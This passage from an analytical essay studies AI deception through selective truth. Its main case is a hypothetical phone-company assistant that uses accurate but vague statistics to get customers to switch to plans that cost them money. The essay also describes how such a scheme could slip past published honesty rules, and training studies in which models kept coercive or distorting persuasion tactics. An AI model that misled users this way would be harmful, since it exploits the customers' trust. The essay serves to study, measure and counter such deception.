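Suppose a phone company's assistant can see from each customer's past usage whether a new plan would save her money. The plan would save money for 30 customers in 100. Customers switch if they think the chance that they will save is at least one half. The assistant tells those 30 customers, and 30 of the other 70, that "half of the customers who get this message save money". It tells the remaining 40 that the plan is not for them. The company publishes this rule. This is the prosecutor's scheme again, with an informed sender, and 60 customers switch, including 30 for whom the plan is wrong.

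Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. They don't require the AI to have beliefs or goals of its own. The assistant clearly pursues another outcome, sales. But its message is true, and a customer who believes it and puts her own chance at one half has no obviously false belief. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, also leaves intention out of its definition. Its test is whether signals lead the receiver to incorrect beliefs and to actions that benefit the AI system. The assistant clearly benefits, but it is doubtful that the customer's belief is incorrect.

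A second test, from Park and colleagues, is whether people would call the behavior deceptive if a human did it. Many people would call a sales agent deceptive if the agent had just seen that the plan would cost a customer money and told her only that half of such customers save. The published rule weakens that accusation, but only if the customer has read it.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, gives a firmer answer. It defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. It identifies beliefs by behavior, so an agent believes something if she acts as though she had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had she observed it to be false. A customer who switches acts as she would if she had seen that the plan saves her money. By this standard she believes that it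 does, even at a probability of one half, and the belief is false. If the assistant sends the message in order to produce that response, it deceives her. This definition avoids the question of whether a posterior of one half can be a false belief, but it implies that a gambler who knowingly takes an even bet believes she will win.

Shkolnikov defines deceit as an output that misrepresents the information known to the system, with the intent both to mislead and to achieve an objective. The assistant knows that the plan is wrong for this customer, and the phrase "half of the customers" conceals that. The message also misrepresents what the assistant knows if the customer takes it as the assistant's best judgment of her case, but not if she takes it as a statistic.

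Shkolnikov also proposes a test for intent. A false report shows deceit only if the system favors it because of the advantage gained by misleading. One could change the assistant's instructions so that the company loses money on each switch. If the assistant kept sending the vague message to the same 30 customers, the sales advantage would not explain it. Even if the message did change with the advantage, Shkolnikov adds, this would not show that the model developed the objective on its own; here, the company supplied it.

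The difference may matter in law. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits deploying systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort behavior and cause significant harm. They also hold that a model can deceive without stating anything false, and cite research in which language models stayed literally accurate but chose phrasing that shifted how legislation would be interpreted. Telling only the truth would therefore not by itself protect an assistant from a charge of deception.

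### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models' behavior that cover more than false statements. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should not mislead users, either by intentionally saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication, and discourages deliberate vagueness.

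The phone assistant breaks both sets of rules. It withholds the one fact that would change the customer's decision, and it is deliberately vague. Calibration does not excuse this, because the rules concern what the assistant knows and leaves out. Publishing the scheme would probably not help, since the customer would still lack the fact.

The company could get around this by hiding the usage data from the assistant. Suppose a separate program sorts the customers and passes on only a label, "g" or "i". The assistant then has no more information than it reports, so it withholds nothing when it says that half of the customers labelled "g" save money. It follows its honesty rules, and the same 30 customers still switch to the wrong plan. Rules about what an AI says can't prevent a scheme built into the information it receives. The company now chooses the test, as the prosecutor did, and the assistant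 reports the result.

### Disclosing the policy

If the user's ignorance of the scheme causes the worst errors, one remedy is to tell her about it. This would help the naive user a lot, because it would restore the limit on false certainty. But a general warning that "this chatbot may be sycophantic" only puts her in the position of Chandra and colleagues' informed user, who still doesn't know how much to discount what the chatbot says.

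She needs two numbers: how often the bot supports a claim like hers when the claim is true, and how often when it is false. For the factual sycophant these were 84 and 64 percent, and she would multiply her odds by their ratio. The numbers have to apply to the model's current version and instructions, as the two versions of GPT-4o show. They should also come from someone other than the persuader. In the experiments described earlier, language models readily accepted offers from a persuader that described its own scheme, although nothing made the persuader follow it.

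Even perfect disclosure would not stop the prosecutor's scheme, because the scheme works only if the judge knows the test. A company that sells by persuasion could likewise gain from disclosure, by earning enough trust to mislead some customers.

### Measuring errors separately for each true state

The usual checks on an AI system's honesty would miss the phone company's scheme, because the assistant's claims are all accurate and its probabilities are calibrated. The error rates within each group reveal it. None of the 30 customers who would save money fail to switch, but 30 of the 70 who would lose money switch anyway.

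To test persuasive systems this way, an evaluator could choose questions with known answers, give users different starting opinions, and record how often they end up with the wrong belief or action for each correct answer. None of the training studies above report these rates. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the accuracy of claims, El and Zou the share of misleading messages, and Wei and colleagues fabrications and other forbidden tactics. A factual sycophant would score perfectly on claim accuracy while leaving 15 percent of naive users certain of a falsehood.

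A cheap medical test can also have unequal error rates, so they don't prove wrongdoing. The evaluator also has to ask how well users would have done if the system had told them everything it knew. If users had known everything the phone assistant knew, none of them would have chosen wrongly. If the company had hidden the usage data from the assistant, the evaluator would have to include what the company knew. The results may also depend on how finely the evaluator divides users into groups, as with the innocent defendants without alibis.

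### Rewarding accuracy instead of agreement

The most direct remedy is to change what developers reward. Wei and colleagues first tried several less direct ones. Describing acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt, and training on clean examples, initially reduced the bad tactics, but they returned as training continued. Teaching the model to recognize fabrications made it nearly perfect at spotting them but hardly changed how often it used forbidden tactics.

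Penalties were more effective, and deducting 0.3 points of reward for each forbidden tactic cut the number of such tactics by more than half. Both models still became more persuasive, the smaller by about 27 percent and the larger by about 26 percent, though these gains were much smaller than without the penalty. The drop in forbidden tactics was mostly in coercive ones, such as pressing the juror to update her belief. Distortion of the facts was harder to remove. This kind of penalty also covers only the tactics on a list, and a model could avoid all of them by selectively presenting true evidence.

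Rewarding the user's accuracy would cover selective truth as well. Suppose the prosecutor pays a penalty of w times the squared error in the judge's final probability of guilt. When her posterior is correct at μ, the expected squared error is

μ(1 − μ)² + (1 − μ)μ² = μ(1 − μ).

This is 0.21 with no investigation. Under his usual scheme it is 0.25 in the 60 percent of cases where she ends at one half, and zero in the rest, for an average of 0.15. Full disclosure brings it to zero. His payoff is therefore 0.6 − 0.15w from the usual scheme and 0.3 from full disclosure, and no other scheme beats both. He discloses everything only if w is above 2. Below that, the usual scheme is still his best, so a developer who adds a small accuracy bonus to a large reward for persuasion may see no improvement.

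A judge who believes that every "g" proves guilt is easier to protect. Each innocent person the prosecutor incriminates wins him one conviction but brings a penalty of w, because it moves her belief in that person's guilt from 0 to 1. He therefore stops incriminating innocent people when w is above 1.

To use such a reward, developers need to know the right answer and what the user ends up believing. That is feasible for questions about product specifications or a phone bill. The reward couldn't be used for the Old Bailey trials because the records give the verdict but not who was guilty. Many of the political questions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also have no agreed answer.
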